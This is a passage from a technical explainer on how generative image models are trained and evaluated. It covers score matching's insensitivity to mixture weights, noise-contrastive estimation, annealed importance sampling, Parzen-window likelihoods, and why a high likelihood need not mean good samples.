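Nijkamp and colleagues did manage to train models whose long-run samples stayed realistic. They changed several things at once:

- **Noise.** The non-convergent models trained well with no noise in the Langevin steps at all. Convergent training needed noise, and a step size close to the spread of the data in its narrowest direction. For images of 32 by 32 pixels with values between −1 and 1, this was about 0.015.
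- **Chains.** They used 500 steps per update instead of 100, and continued from a store of 10,000 earlier samples. Starting from fresh noise each time would have required about 20,000 steps.
- **Optimiser.** They replaced Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the size of each parameter's updates, with plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate.

However, Nijkamp and colleagues accept a long chain as approximately converged if it started from data or stored samples, even when it can't cross from one mode to another. Realistic long-run images are therefore good evidence that the energy function has the right shape around each mode, but they provide little evidence about whether the model gives tulips and roses the right relative probabilities.

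### Score matching and the two-Gaussian example

The Langevin formula contains only the gradient of the energy. That gradient, with its sign reversed, is the gradient of the log-probability, and statisticians call it the score function. (This use of "score" has nothing to do with proxy scores.) The partition function is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient. Score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, takes advantage of this by training the model's score function to match the data's:

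J = average over the data of ‖∇ log p_data(x) − ∇ log p_model(x)‖²

Nobody knows the score function of real data. But Hyvärinen showed by integration by parts that minimising J is equivalent to minimising an expression that contains only the model's energy, which *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* writes as

average over the data of Σ [½(∂E/∂xᵢ)² − ∂²E/∂xᵢ²]

A researcher can therefore train an energy-based model without running any Markov chain, and also get a number to monitor. For smooth distributions that are positive everywhere, J is zero only when the model equals the data distribution. But J can be extremely close to zero even when the model is badly wrong.

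Suppose the data are single numbers from two bell curves with a variance of 1, one centred at −5 and the other at +5, and half the data come from each. A model has both curves exactly right but gives a weight of 90 per cent to the curve at +5 and 10 per cent to the one at −5. The overlap between the curves is negligible, so its KL divergence from the data is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

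Changing a curve's weight multiplies its density by a constant, which adds a constant to the log-density and leaves the gradient unchanged. So the score functions of the data and the model are practically identical near either peak. They differ noticeably only between the peaks, where both curves contribute substantially to the density. At 0, the data's score function is 0 and the model's is 4, but at a distance of 1 from 0 the difference is less than 0.004. Only about three data points in 100,000 lie within that distance. Because the score-matching loss J averages over the data, it is only 0.000015.

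For comparison, take another model with the correct 50/50 weights but with both curves 0.1 too far to the right.

| Model | KL divergence (nats) | Score-matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 |
| Both curves shifted by 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Weights 90/10 | 0.51 | 0.000015 |

The model with the wrong weights is about a hundred times worse than the shifted one by KL divergence, but more than 600 times better by score-matching loss. More data would not help much. Even with 10,000 data points, there would most likely be none within 1 of the middle, so a training algorithm would have almost nothing from which to learn the weights.

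Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, call this problem blindness. They proved that for a mixture of two Gaussians, the loss goes to zero as the Gaussians become more isolated, whatever their weights. They also describe a worse case, in which the model has a mode that doesn't exist in the data. In one example, the model put 99.9 per cent of its probability in the nonexistent mode, but the loss (defined with an extra factor of ½) was only 0.0000016. The log-likelihood would have been about 6.9 nats too low.

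The problem also occurs with non-Gaussian and discrete distributions. Wenliang and Kanagawa extend the argument to any number of isolated components of any smooth shape. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) tested a discrete version of score matching on mixtures of two Poisson distributions, which describe counts. The method identified the right proportions only when the two distributions overlapped.

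Langevin chains don't solve the problem, since they move by the same gradients. If many chains start at the training data in the example, half begin near each peak, and very few will cross over in any reasonable time. The samples will therefore split about 50/50, like the data, and hide the model's error of weighting the peaks 90/10.

Wenliang and Kanagawa note that a model that gives its modes the wrong weights may still be suitable for local tasks such as denoising, where only the shape of the nearest mode matters. Such a model would be a poor choice for estimating how often something happens.

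### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation avoids the partition function in another way, by turning the problem into classification. A researcher picks a noise distribution q whose density is known, such as a broad Gaussian, and trains a classifier to tell data from noise. The classifier contains a function r(x), its estimate of how many times denser the data are than the noise at x. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, write the usual loss as

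−(average over the data of ln[r/(1 + r)]) − (average over the noise of ln[1/(1 + r)])

With unlimited samples and a flexible enough classifier, the loss is lowest when r(x) equals the data density divided by q(x). Multiplying r(x) by q(x) then gives the data density, already normalised.

This method would detect the wrong weights on the two bell curves if the noise covered both of them. With Gaussian noise that has the same mean (0) and variance (26) as the data, the data are about 4.1 times as dense as the noise at each peak. The model with the wrong weights implies a ratio of 7.4 at +5 and 0.8 at −5, so it would classify a point at −5 as probably noise when the point is about four times as likely to be data. Many data points lie near −5, so the loss would rise noticeably.

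The method fails when the classification task is too easy. Suppose the data density at some image is e⁴⁰ times the noise density, but the classifier estimates the ratio as e²⁰. It still classifies the image correctly with near certainty, and its loss there is about two billionths of a nat, but the log-probability it implies for the image is wrong by 20 nats. Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, it appeared once the KL divergence between data and noise exceeded about 20 nats, and for images the divergence can easily be in the hundreds.

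They isolated the cause with a simple test. The data came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one millionth, the noise came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier had a single parameter, fitted by grid search. This ruled out a poor model or a poor optimiser as the cause. The estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, because fewer than one noise sample in a million lands inside the data's narrow peak. Increasing the number of samples exponentially improved the estimate only linearly.

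A Gaussian fitted to MNIST images scored 2.01 bits per pixel, a negative log-likelihood for which lower is better. An energy-based model trained by noise-contrastive estimation against that Gaussian scored between 1.96 and 2.01, depending on how Rhodes and colleagues estimated its partition function. The model had learned almost nothing beyond the Gaussian, even though its classifier separated digits from noise very well.

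The result with a better noise distribution, a Gaussian copula, is more worrying. The noise alone scored 1.40, and the trained model appeared to improve this to 1.33 when scored with the normalisation that the classifier had learned. Two separate estimates gave the model 1.45 and 1.48, which would make it worse than the noise it started from.

### Intermediate distributions

The main remedies for both problems add a series of intermediate distributions, chosen so that neighbouring ones overlap.

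Telescoping density-ratio estimation, the method that Rhodes and colleagues propose, breaks one easy classification into several harder ones. If p₀ is the data and p₃ the noise, then

p₀/p₃ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × (p₂/p₃)

To get samples of p₁ and p₂, they mix each real image with a noise sample in increasing proportions. They then train a classifier for each neighbouring pair of distributions and multiply the estimated ratios. On the narrow-peak problem, this gave a better estimate with 100 samples than ordinary noise-contrastive estimation did with 100,000. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, it reached 1.35 bits per pixel, about 360 nats per image better than the noise distribution alone.

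A theoretical gap remains because each classifier trains only on samples from two neighbouring distributions, but the final product needs all of them to be accurate at the same image. Rhodes and colleagues saw no sign that this caused problems and suspect that sharing parameters between the classifiers helps, but they say the question needs more study.

The equivalent remedy for score matching is to add noise to the data at several levels and match the score function at each one. Noise widens the modes until they overlap but doesn't change the share of the data that came from each. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 5 in the two-Gaussian example, the loss of the model with the wrong weights rises from 0.000015 to about 0.013, and the loss of the shifted model falls from 0.01 to less than 0.00002. The model with the wrong weights now correctly has the higher loss. Low noise levels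 are still needed to get the shape of each peak right, so the method combines many levels.

Diffusion models train on such a combined loss, and it probably explains much of their success with varied data. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, quantify the effect with a sensitivity index. For a true weight γ* it is

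L(γ*) = the smallest value of (combined loss of a model with weight γ) / (γ − γ*)²

over all other weights γ. The squared error in the weight can't be larger than the loss divided by this index. A low loss therefore guarantees an accurate weight if the index is large, and guarantees very little if it is small. For two Gaussians of equal width, they prove a lower bound on the index that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

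The index depends on the noise schedule, which determines how much of the process happens at each noise level. Dennehy and colleagues trained diffusion models on compressed versions of MNIST ones and eights, of which 40 per cent were ones. With a standard schedule, the share of ones in the generated samples had a relative error of 1 per cent. When they changed the schedule so that the index fell by a factor of ten, the relative error rose to 31 per cent, or about 12 percentage points. The individual samples looked about as good as before.

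Training may not have caused the error. In an experiment with Gaussian mixtures, Dennehy and colleagues skipped training and gave the sampler the exact score function. With only 100 sampling steps and an unfavourable schedule, the sampler still produced the wrong mode weights, although the centre and spread of each mode were accurate. They warn that fast samplers, which save time by taking fewer steps, may make the same error.

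Other recent work suggests that adding noise may not be enough to fix the problem. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves, for mixtures of regression models, that at any fixed noise level the training signal for the mixture weights vanishes as the components move apart, so the amount of noise has to suit the distance between modes. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026), which proposes a different training loss, notes that the modes are still separate at some noise levels, so a loss averaged over all levels may remain insensitive to their weights. It also shows that matching second derivatives instead of first ones doesn't help.

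These warnings are compatible with the results of Dennehy and colleagues, whose proof covers only two Gaussian modes. Noise at several scales seems to work well when enough of the training happens at the noise levels where the modes merge. This is hard to check, because calculating the sensitivity index requires the true weight and the true score function. On real data, Dennehy and colleagues had to use a trained model in place of the true score function.

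Tempering, an older idea, divides the energy by a temperature above 1, which lowers the barriers between modes and lets a chain cross them. Unlike noise, it changes the modes' weights: in the two-Gaussian model, a temperature of 2 turns 90/10 into 75/25. Parallel tempering deals with this by running chains at several temperatures and swapping their states under a rule that preserves the correct distribution at temperature 1. When Wenliang and Kanagawa combined noise and tempering in a test of sample quality, the test became more sensitive to missing modes and wrong weights but still couldn't reliably identify the right proportions.

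For data with known groups, *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) suggests the simpler workaround of clustering the data, fitting a separate model to each cluster, and weighting each model by the number of data points in its cluster. This only works if the clusters are separate and the clustering algorithm finds them.

Known groups also let researchers test the proportions directly. *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* replaces the Markov chain with a neural network that learns to produce samples from the energy function. Its test data combined four MNIST digits in each image, which gives 10,000 possible combinations, and a digit classifier counted how often each one appeared. The new method produced all 10,000, with a KL divergence of 0.05 between the real and generated proportions. A well-regarded GAN produced 9,538, but its proportions were much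 further from the real ones, with a divergence of 0.91. This test needs a reliable classifier and a complete list of the modes, and nobody has such a list for ordinary photographs.

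## How far can an estimated likelihood be trusted?

Researchers can calculate the exact likelihood of a small RBM, but an RBM with 500 hidden units has 2^500 joint hidden states, so any likelihood reported for it is an estimate. Researchers also have to estimate the likelihood of a VAE, and a GAN has no usable likelihood without an added assumption about noise. In all these cases the estimate is itself a proxy score, and its error can be larger than the difference between the models being compared.

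### Why the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is usually too low

A VAE or a GAN draws a code z from a simple distribution p(z), called the prior, and turns the code into an image. The probability of an image x is therefore the average of p(x|z), the probability of the image given the code, over all codes, weighted by p(z). The simplest way to estimate it is to draw some codes from the prior and average p(x|z) over them. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals p(x).

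But people report the logarithm of the estimate, which is too low on average. Suppose 1 per cent of codes give an image a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and all the others give it 10⁻²⁰. The true probability is about 10⁻¹², or −27.6 nats. An estimate from a single code will be −46.1 nats 99 times out of 100 and −23.0 nats once, so the average is −45.8. With 100 codes the average is −34.2, because more than a third of sets of 100 contain none of the higher-probability codes. It takes about 1,000 codes to bring the average within 0.1 nats of the true value.

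The same thing happens with any unbiased estimate p̂ that is never negative. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so an estimate that is too low loses more than an equally large overestimate gains. This is Jensen's inequality:

average of ln p̂ ≤ ln (average of p̂) = ln p(x)

Large overestimates are also rare. The chance that ln p̂ exceeds the true value by more than b nats is below e^(−b), which is 0.7 per cent for 5 nats. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) calls such an estimate a stochastic lower bound. No similar limit applies to underestimates.

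### Parzen windows

For years, the standard way to give a GAN a likelihood was to use Parzen windows, also called kernel density estimation. Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014), in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, describe the procedure in three steps:

1. Generate a set of K samples from the model, typically 10,000.
2. Put a small Gaussian of width σ around each sample and average them, which gives the density p̂(x) = (1/K) Σ N(x; xₖ, σ²I).
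3. Calculate the log-likelihood of held-out images under that density.

Researchers usually choose the width σ that gives the best score on a separate validation set. The method is popular because it requires only samples from the model.

Parzen window estimation works badly for images because they have so many dimensions. Even a very large sample rarely contains anything close to a given test image, so the kernel width σ has to be large, and the resulting density is a blurred version of the model's. Theis and colleagues tested the method on a Gaussian fitted to patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, for which they knew the true likelihood. The estimate was still far off with a very large number of samples.

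The Parzen estimate is inaccurate, and it also ranks models incorrectly. Theis and colleagues collected Parzen scores for models trained on MNIST. A GAN scored 225 nats and an early diffusion model 220. Real training images, treated as if they were a model's samples, scored 243. Theis and colleagues then used the k-means algorithm to sort the training images into 10,000 clusters and averaged the images in each one. A model that outputs only these averages scored 313, although its true log-likelihood is minus infinity because it can't produce any other image.

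The averages score higher because the Parzen score depends on how close the nearest samples are to each test image. The squared distance between two images from the same cluster includes both images' differences from the cluster's average. The squared distance from an image to the average includes only one of those differences, so it is about half as large. If a single cluster accounted for each test image and the differences were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, halving the squared distance would raise the score by (784/2) ln 2, or 272 nats, once σ was adjusted. The actual advantage was 70 nats. A model can therefore raise its Parzen score by producing typical, slightly blurred digits instead of realistic ones.

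### Importance weights and annealing

A better estimator looks for the codes that could have produced the test image. VAEs come with an encoder, which proposes likely codes for a given image through a distribution q(z|x). To compute the importance-weighted bound, a researcher draws K codes from the encoder, gives each the weight

w = p(z) p(x|z) / q(z|x)

and takes the logarithm of the average weight. Dividing by q(z|x) corrects for the fact that the codes came from the encoder and not from the prior. With one code per image, the expected result is the ordinary lower bound that VAEs train on, and more codes make it tighter. The bound is still poor if the encoder rarely proposes the right codes, and a GAN has no encoder.

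Annealed importance sampling (AIS), which Radford Neal introduced in 2001, starts from the prior and moves gradually towards the right codes. It uses a series of intermediate distributions

fₜ(z) = p(z) p(x|z)^βₜ

where β rises from 0 to 1. At 0, the image has no influence and the distribution is the prior. At 1, it is proportional to the posterior, the distribution of codes given the image. Each run goes as follows:

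1. Draw a code from the prior and set the weight w to 1.
2. Move to the next β and multiply w by fₜ(z)/fₜ₋₁(z), which equals p(x|z) raised to the increase in β.
3. Move the code with a Markov chain step that leaves the new intermediate distribution unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average of the final weights over several runs is an unbiased estimate of p(x), no matter how few intermediate distributions are used. Using more of them makes the estimate less variable. If the image has a log-probability of −2,000 nats given a code, one of 10,000 equal steps changes the log-weight by 0.2 nats, whereas a single jump from prior to posterior would change it by 2,000.

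### Bracketing the truth on simulated data

AIS gives a lower bound on ln p(x), and an upper bound would show how far below the true value it could be. Grosse and colleagues point out that upper bounds should be harder to obtain, because a lower bound requires finding only some regions of high probability, while an upper bound requires showing that there are no others.

Their solution, bidirectional Monte Carlo, uses data simulated from the model. The researcher draws a code from the prior and generates an image from it. That code is an exact sample from the posterior for that image, since the pair has the same joint distribution whichever of the two is drawn first. Running AIS backwards from this code to the prior gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p(x). The logarithm of this estimate is on average below −ln p(x), so its negative gives an upper bound on ln p(x). If the forward and backward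 estimates of ln p(x) agree to within a nat, they are very unlikely to be off by more than a few nats.

The guarantee covers only the simulated images. Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2022) argue in *Optimization of Annealed Importance Sampling Hyperparameters* that this makes the test less objective, because the estimates are more accurate for images close to the model. If a GAN never generates a certain style of 2, the simulated images won't include that style, so the test can't show how accurate AIS is on real 2s written that way.

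### Three estimators on the same six models

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, compared the three estimators on VAEs, GANs and generative moment matching networks (GMMNs), which learn to match statistics of the data. They trained each kind of model on MNIST with codes of 10 and 50 numbers. They ran AIS with 10,000 intermediate distributions and 16 chains, and computed the Parzen estimate from a million samples.

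| Model | AIS (nats) | Parzen windows | Importance-weighted | Gap between the two bounds on simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 991 | 351 | 826 | 1.5 |
| VAE-10 | 705 | 409 | 486 | 0.8 |
| GAN-50 | 627 | 300 | – | 10.0 |
| GMMN-50 | 593 | 277 | – | 1.1 |
| GMMN-10 | 347 | 263 | – | 0.6 |
| GAN-10 | 329 | 260 | – | 0.9 |

All three estimators are lower bounds here, so the highest figure in each row is almost certainly the closest to the true likelihood. Parzen windows put the four GANs and GMMNs in the right order but reverse the two VAEs, giving the higher score to the one that is 286 nats worse. They also shrink the differences between models. The larger GMMN beats the smaller one by 247 nats according to AIS but by 14 according to Parzen windows. The importance-weighted bound ranks the VAEs correctly but is at least 165 nats too low for one and 219 for the other.

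The estimators can also show different trends as a single model trains. The importance-weighted bound for VAE-50 began to fall after 200 passes through the data, while the AIS estimate held steady. Wu and colleagues infer that the encoder was overfitting more than the generator. Someone using the bound to decide when to stop training would have wrongly attributed the fall to the generator. For a GMMN, the Parzen estimate levelled off while the likelihood was still improving.

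The GAN figures depend on an assumption about noise. A GAN turns each code into exactly one image, so its images fill only a thin surface in the space of all images, and the density at any test image is either zero or infinite. Wu and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise of a fixed width to every model's output, and the figure of 627 nats is for the GAN with this noise added.

To check whether the choice of noise put the GANs and GMMNs at a disadvantage, they chose the best noise width separately for each image, which gives an upper limit on what a wider family of noise distributions could achieve. The validation scores rose by between 39 and 79 nats, far less than the 364 nats that separate VAE-50 from GAN-50. But the noise strongly affects the absolute scores. A VAE that learned its own noise level for each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats, partly by learning that pixels at the edge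 are nearly always black.

The gap of 10 nats for GAN-50 looks small next to these differences, but a serious defect can cost less than that. Of 100 images from GAN-50, 37 were ones and only one was a two. Wu and colleagues calculate that getting the shares of the digits wrong by a factor of ten costs at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. (Theis and colleagues use similar arithmetic to construct models with high likelihoods and terrible samples.)

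### Energy-based models, where the error flatters the model

For an energy-based model, AIS estimates the partition function Z. The chain starts from a simple distribution and moves towards the model's own. The average weight is again unbiased, so the estimate of ln Z is usually too low. The log-likelihood of an image is the negative of its energy, minus ln Z (in an RBM, the free energy replaces the energy), so an estimate of ln Z that is too low makes the model look better than it is.

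If the chains account for only half of Z, the estimated log-likelihood is ln 2, or 0.7 nats, too high. If they account for only a thousandth, it is 6.9 nats too high. Bengio and colleagues warn that such errors are especially dangerous when comparing models, because the size of the error can differ from model to model.

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing*, showed how large the errors can get. They ran AIS on RBMs trained on MNIST, with 100,000 intermediate distributions and two starting distributions. The uniform one makes each pixel black or white with equal probability, and the data-based one sets each pixel independently, with the same probability of being on as in the training images. They also ran a reverse estimator, which starts at a test image and usually underestimates the likelihood.

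| RBM | Exact | AIS, uniform start | Reverse, uniform start | AIS, data-based start | Reverse, data-based start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1, 20 hidden units | −164.50 | −164.51 | −165.33 | −164.50 | −164.11 |
| CD-1, 500 hidden units | unknown | −106.52 | −150.78 | −124.09 | −124.77 |
| Persistent CD, 500 hidden units | unknown | −99.99 | −101.07 | −101.28 | −101.26 |
| CD-25, 500 hidden units | unknown | −86.42 | −88.51 | −86.35 | −86.39 |

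For the CD-1 machine with 500 hidden units, starting AIS from the uniform distribution raises the estimated log-likelihood by almost 18 nats compared with the other starting point. Since both AIS runs tend to underestimate Z, the estimate from the uniform start is at most about one forty-millionth of the true value. The AIS estimate appeared to level off as Burda and colleagues added intermediate distributions, so someone who ran only AIS might have taken it as final. The 44-nat gap between AIS and the reverse estimator reveals the problem.

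The reverse estimator is meant to be conservative, but it can overestimate the RBM's likelihood. It gives a lower bound on the likelihood under the distribution that a finite annealing run produces, and that distribution may fit the data better than the RBM does. This happened with the small CD-1 RBM, which put 93 per cent of its probability on a single hidden state. The annealing run spread its probability more widely, and the estimate came out 0.4 nats above the exact value.

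Bengio and colleagues proposed another conservative estimator, which draws hidden states from the model's own Markov chain and averages the probability of each test image given those states. On an RBM with 5 hidden units, it gave −180.7 nats after 30,000 samples, against an exact value of −180.2. On a larger RBM, it gave −170 after 150,000 samples, while AIS gave −64. Much of that difference probably comes from slow mixing, which lowers this estimate even if the model's distribution is good. The estimator is therefore a poor way to measure the likelihood separately from the sampler.

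AIS can also fail as a signal for when to stop training. Schulz, Müller and Behnke report in *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning* that in certain cases AIS completely failed to detect that training had diverged.

A small spread between runs is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, though people often judge estimates this way. If every chain misses the same mode, all the weights can be similar and the spread will be small. Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz make the same point about the effective sample size, a common diagnostic that is high when the weights are nearly equal. Checking with a second method can also fail. Grosse and colleagues report that very different algorithms have produced nearly the same wrong value with little apparent uncertainty.

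Mathematical guarantees for AIS are recent. Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, describe theirs as a first step. They prove that AIS can estimate Z to within a relative error ε, with high probability, at a cost of roughly

d β² A² / ε⁴

Here d is the number of dimensions, β (a different quantity from the annealing parameter) limits how sharply the energy can curve, and A, the action, measures how much the intermediate distributions have to change on the way from start to target. Halving ε multiplies the required computation by 16. The result shows which factors make an estimate need more computation, but using it to decide how long to run AIS on a trained neural network requires knowing β and A, and neither is easy to obtain.

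### Diffusion models and whole-number pixels

Published likelihoods for diffusion models come from two calculations. One is the lower bound from training, which sums the model's errors over the denoising steps. The other replaces the random denoising process with a deterministic one, the probability flow, which moves each image along a smooth path to pure noise. The log-density of the image is the log-density of the resulting noise plus a correction for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space.

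In practice, the flow calculation relies on a numerical solver and usually on a random estimate of the correction, so it can err in either direction, even though it is often called exact. It also gives the likelihood under the deterministic sampler, which has the same distribution as the random sampler only if the network has learned the score function perfectly. If one paper reports the bound and another reports the flow calculation, part of the difference between their results may come from the method.

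A flow can also reach a high likelihood without learning anything about images, because it assigns a density to continuous values while images store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Training can place a very narrow spike of density on each whole number. If every spike is a millionth as wide as the distance between neighbouring values, the log-likelihood rises by 13.8 nats per pixel.

The usual remedy is dequantisation, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Theis and colleagues prove that, with uniform noise, the average log-density of the noisy images is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the original whole-number images. The bound is loose when the density varies within the interval for one pixel value. For example, if the density is 1.5 in one half of an interval and 0.5 in the other, the total probability is 1, with a logarithm of 0, but the average log-density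 is −0.14 nats. If the same gap occurred at each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image, it would add up to 442 nats. Other ways of adding the noise can tighten the bound, which improves the reported figure even if the network stays the same.

*Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) compares figures from several of these methods in one table. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reports −7.27 bits per dimension for StyleGAN-XL and −6.68 for BigGAN-DiffAug, both GANs, compared with −3.35 for Glow, a normalising flow, and −2.99 for DDPM++, a diffusion model. The GAN figures come from AIS with 500 steps and 4 chains, after adding Gaussian noise whose variance equals the GAN's average squared error in reproducing a training image.

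The choice of Gaussian noise largely determines the result. If the typical error is s pixel levels, out of 256, the average score can't be much better than −log₂(4.13 s). To match Glow, a GAN would have to reproduce unseen photographs with a typical error of about 2.5 levels. The GANs' low scores are good evidence that they can't reproduce particular photographs closely, but they don't show how much worse than Glow a GAN would be with a more suitable noise distribution. Friedman and Weiss accept that the Gaussian may be too simple, and put more trust in comparisons between GANs.

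### Which published figures can be compared

Two likelihoods are comparable only if they are computed on the same data in the same form. Wu and colleagues' VAE-50 scores 991 nats on greyscale MNIST with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, the same model would score about −3,360, because stretching the scale by a factor of 256 subtracts ln 256 for each of the 784 pixels. Neither score can be compared with the −86 nats of a good RBM on black-and-white MNIST. Black-and-white versions also differ in how they are made. Bengio and colleagues set each pixel by a fixed threshold, but others draw it at random according to its grey level, which adds noise that no model can predict. The score of −64 for Bengio and colleagues' RBM is therefore no evidence that it is better than one that scores −86.

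When the data do match, the direction of the errors matters. If a lower bound on one model's likelihood is above the exact likelihood of another, the first model has the higher likelihood. If the bound is below, either model could have the higher likelihood. Estimates are usually too low for VAEs and too high for RBMs, so when a VAE scores higher than an RBM, its likelihood is very probably higher, but when the RBM scores higher, the gap may be due to estimation error.

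The lead also has to be larger than the estimation error and the effect of any added noise. VAE-50's lead over GAN-50 is easily large enough, but GMMN-10's lead over GAN-10 is not, because on the validation images it shrinks from 16 nats with a fixed noise width to less than 3 when the width can vary from image to image. For RBMs with hundreds of hidden units, a difference of a few nats is credible only if AIS and a reverse estimator agree more closely than that, preferably from more than one starting distribution.

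## Does a high likelihood mean good samples or normal inputs?

Even if a researcher can calculate a model's likelihood exactly, without the estimation errors that affect VAEs, GANs and large RBMs, a high likelihood does not imply that the model produces realistic samples. An image can also have a high likelihood under the model without resembling the training images.

Researchers usually report the likelihood of images in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so lower is better. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, so a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is a difference of about 21 nats for the whole image.

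### A lookup table and a mixture with noise

Theis and colleagues describe a model with excellent samples and a terrible likelihood. It stores N training images, and to generate a sample it picks one at random and adds noise too faint to see. If the noise has width ε, the model's density is

q(x) = (1/N) Σ N(x; xₙ, ε²I)

Every sample from the lookup table looks like a real photograph because it is a stored photograph with very little noise added. Held-out photographs, however, are not in the table. Suppose one of them differs from the nearest stored image by 30 brightness levels in a typical pixel value, and the noise has a width of one level. Each value then adds 30²/2, or 450 nats, to the negative log-likelihood, which is about 650 bits per dimension. A white-noise model, in which all 256 levels of every value are equally likely, gives a figure of only 8 bits. Widening the lookup table's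 noise to 30 levels would reduce its figure to about 7 bits, but its samples would then look very grainy.

The opposite case combines a good model p with a bad model q, such as white noise. The mixture draws from p 1 per cent of the time and from q the other 99 per cent, so nearly all its samples are noise. But its density at any image is at least 0.01 p(x), and therefore

ln[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100

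The mixture loses at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image, compared with the good model. On a 32 by 32 colour image this is about 0.002 bits per dimension, which is too small to show up reliably in scores reported to two decimal places. Even a mixture that drew from the good model only once in 1.8 billion samples would lose at most about 0.01 bits per dimension.

The loss is so small because it doesn't grow with the size of the image, while the log-likelihood does. Theis and colleagues note that different models' log-likelihoods on such images can differ by thousands of nats. They also point out that if q were the lookup table instead of noise, the mixture would produce realistic images 99 per cent of the time and again lose at most 4.61 nats, so anyone can give any model realistic samples with almost no loss in likelihood.

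The mixture with noise is useless for generating images, but it still works well for inpainting, which means filling in the missing part of an image. Given the visible part x, the mixture relies on the good model with weight

α = 1 / (1 + 99 q(x)/p(x))

If half of a 32 by 32 photograph is visible, and the good model needs 3 bits per dimension while the white noise model needs 8, then p(x) is about e^5,300 times q(x). Given the visible half, the noise model's weight is less than 10^−2,000, so the mixture fills in the missing half as the good model would. The same holds when the mixture predicts a label from a given image. The noise dominates only when the mixture generates images from scratch. The mixture's likelihood is therefore a better guide than its samples to how well it restores damaged photographs.

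### What the two constructions prove

Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and the appearance of samples are "largely independent", but their constructions prove only that neither guarantees the other. One construction is a model that is 99 per cent white noise, which nobody trains in practice. Among the models people do train, likelihood and sample quality could still be correlated, as they were in the experiment by Gerhard and colleagues with small image patches.

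A high likelihood guarantees good samples, but only if it is extremely close to the best possible value. Suppose a share w of a model's samples are images that never occur in the data. The model has only 1 − w of its probability left for real images, so its forward KL divergence from the data is at least −ln(1 − w). A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore allows at most 1 per cent of samples to be such images, while 4.61 nats allows up to 99 per cent. Published models still improve on each other by tens of nats per image, and nobody knows the entropy of photographs, so nobody can show that a model is close enough for the guarantee to be useful.

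So experiments are needed to show whether likelihood and sample quality go together in practice. Most of these experiments measure sample quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of a classifier's features for real and generated images. Lower scores are better, but FID is also a proxy and has its own weaknesses.

GANs give mixed evidence. On CIFAR-10, Friedman and Weiss list a better FID for StyleGAN-XL (1.88) than for BigGAN-DiffAug (8.7), but StyleGAN-XL's estimated likelihood is worse by 0.59 bits per dimension. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, StyleGAN-XL beats another version of BigGAN on both scores. These likelihoods are weaker evidence than diffusion models' likelihoods because they depend on the Gaussian noise that Friedman and Weiss added to the GANs' outputs.

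### Why diffusion models trade one for the other

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that the usual losses for training a diffusion model all have the form

L = ½ ∫ w(λ) × (average squared error in the predicted noise) dλ

Here λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so a high λ means little noise. The weighting w(λ) determines how much each noise level contributes to the loss. If w is 1 everywhere, minimising the loss maximises the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood. The best-looking samples came from other weightings. For example, one popular loss uses w = 1/cosh(λ/2), which is 1 at λ = 0 and about 0.013 at λ = 10.

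At λ = 10, with pixels scaled between −1 and 1, the noise is smaller than the step between adjacent levels on the 256-level brightness scale. Likelihood gives full weight to errors at this noise level, although nobody could see them. The popular loss gives them almost no weight and puts most of its weight on noisier images, where the network has to determine which objects are present and where they are.

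Kingma and Gao also prove that if w never decreases as the noise increases, minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood bound on images with random amounts of noise added. A model trained this way for sample quality is therefore still a likelihood model, but mostly of noisy images.

They tested weightings of the form w = σ(k − λ), where σ is the logistic function, on 64×64 ImageNet images. As k grows, the full weight extends to fainter noise and the loss approaches the ordinary likelihood bound. FID was 1.75 at k = 1 and 1.68 at k = 2, then rose to 1.73, 1.80 and 1.94 at k = 3, 4 and 5. So beyond k = 2, the samples got worse as training came closer to maximum likelihood. The original weighting, which is not monotonic, scored 1.85. Another non-monotonic weighting did about as well as its monotonic version, so the theorem doesn't explain which losses produce good samples.

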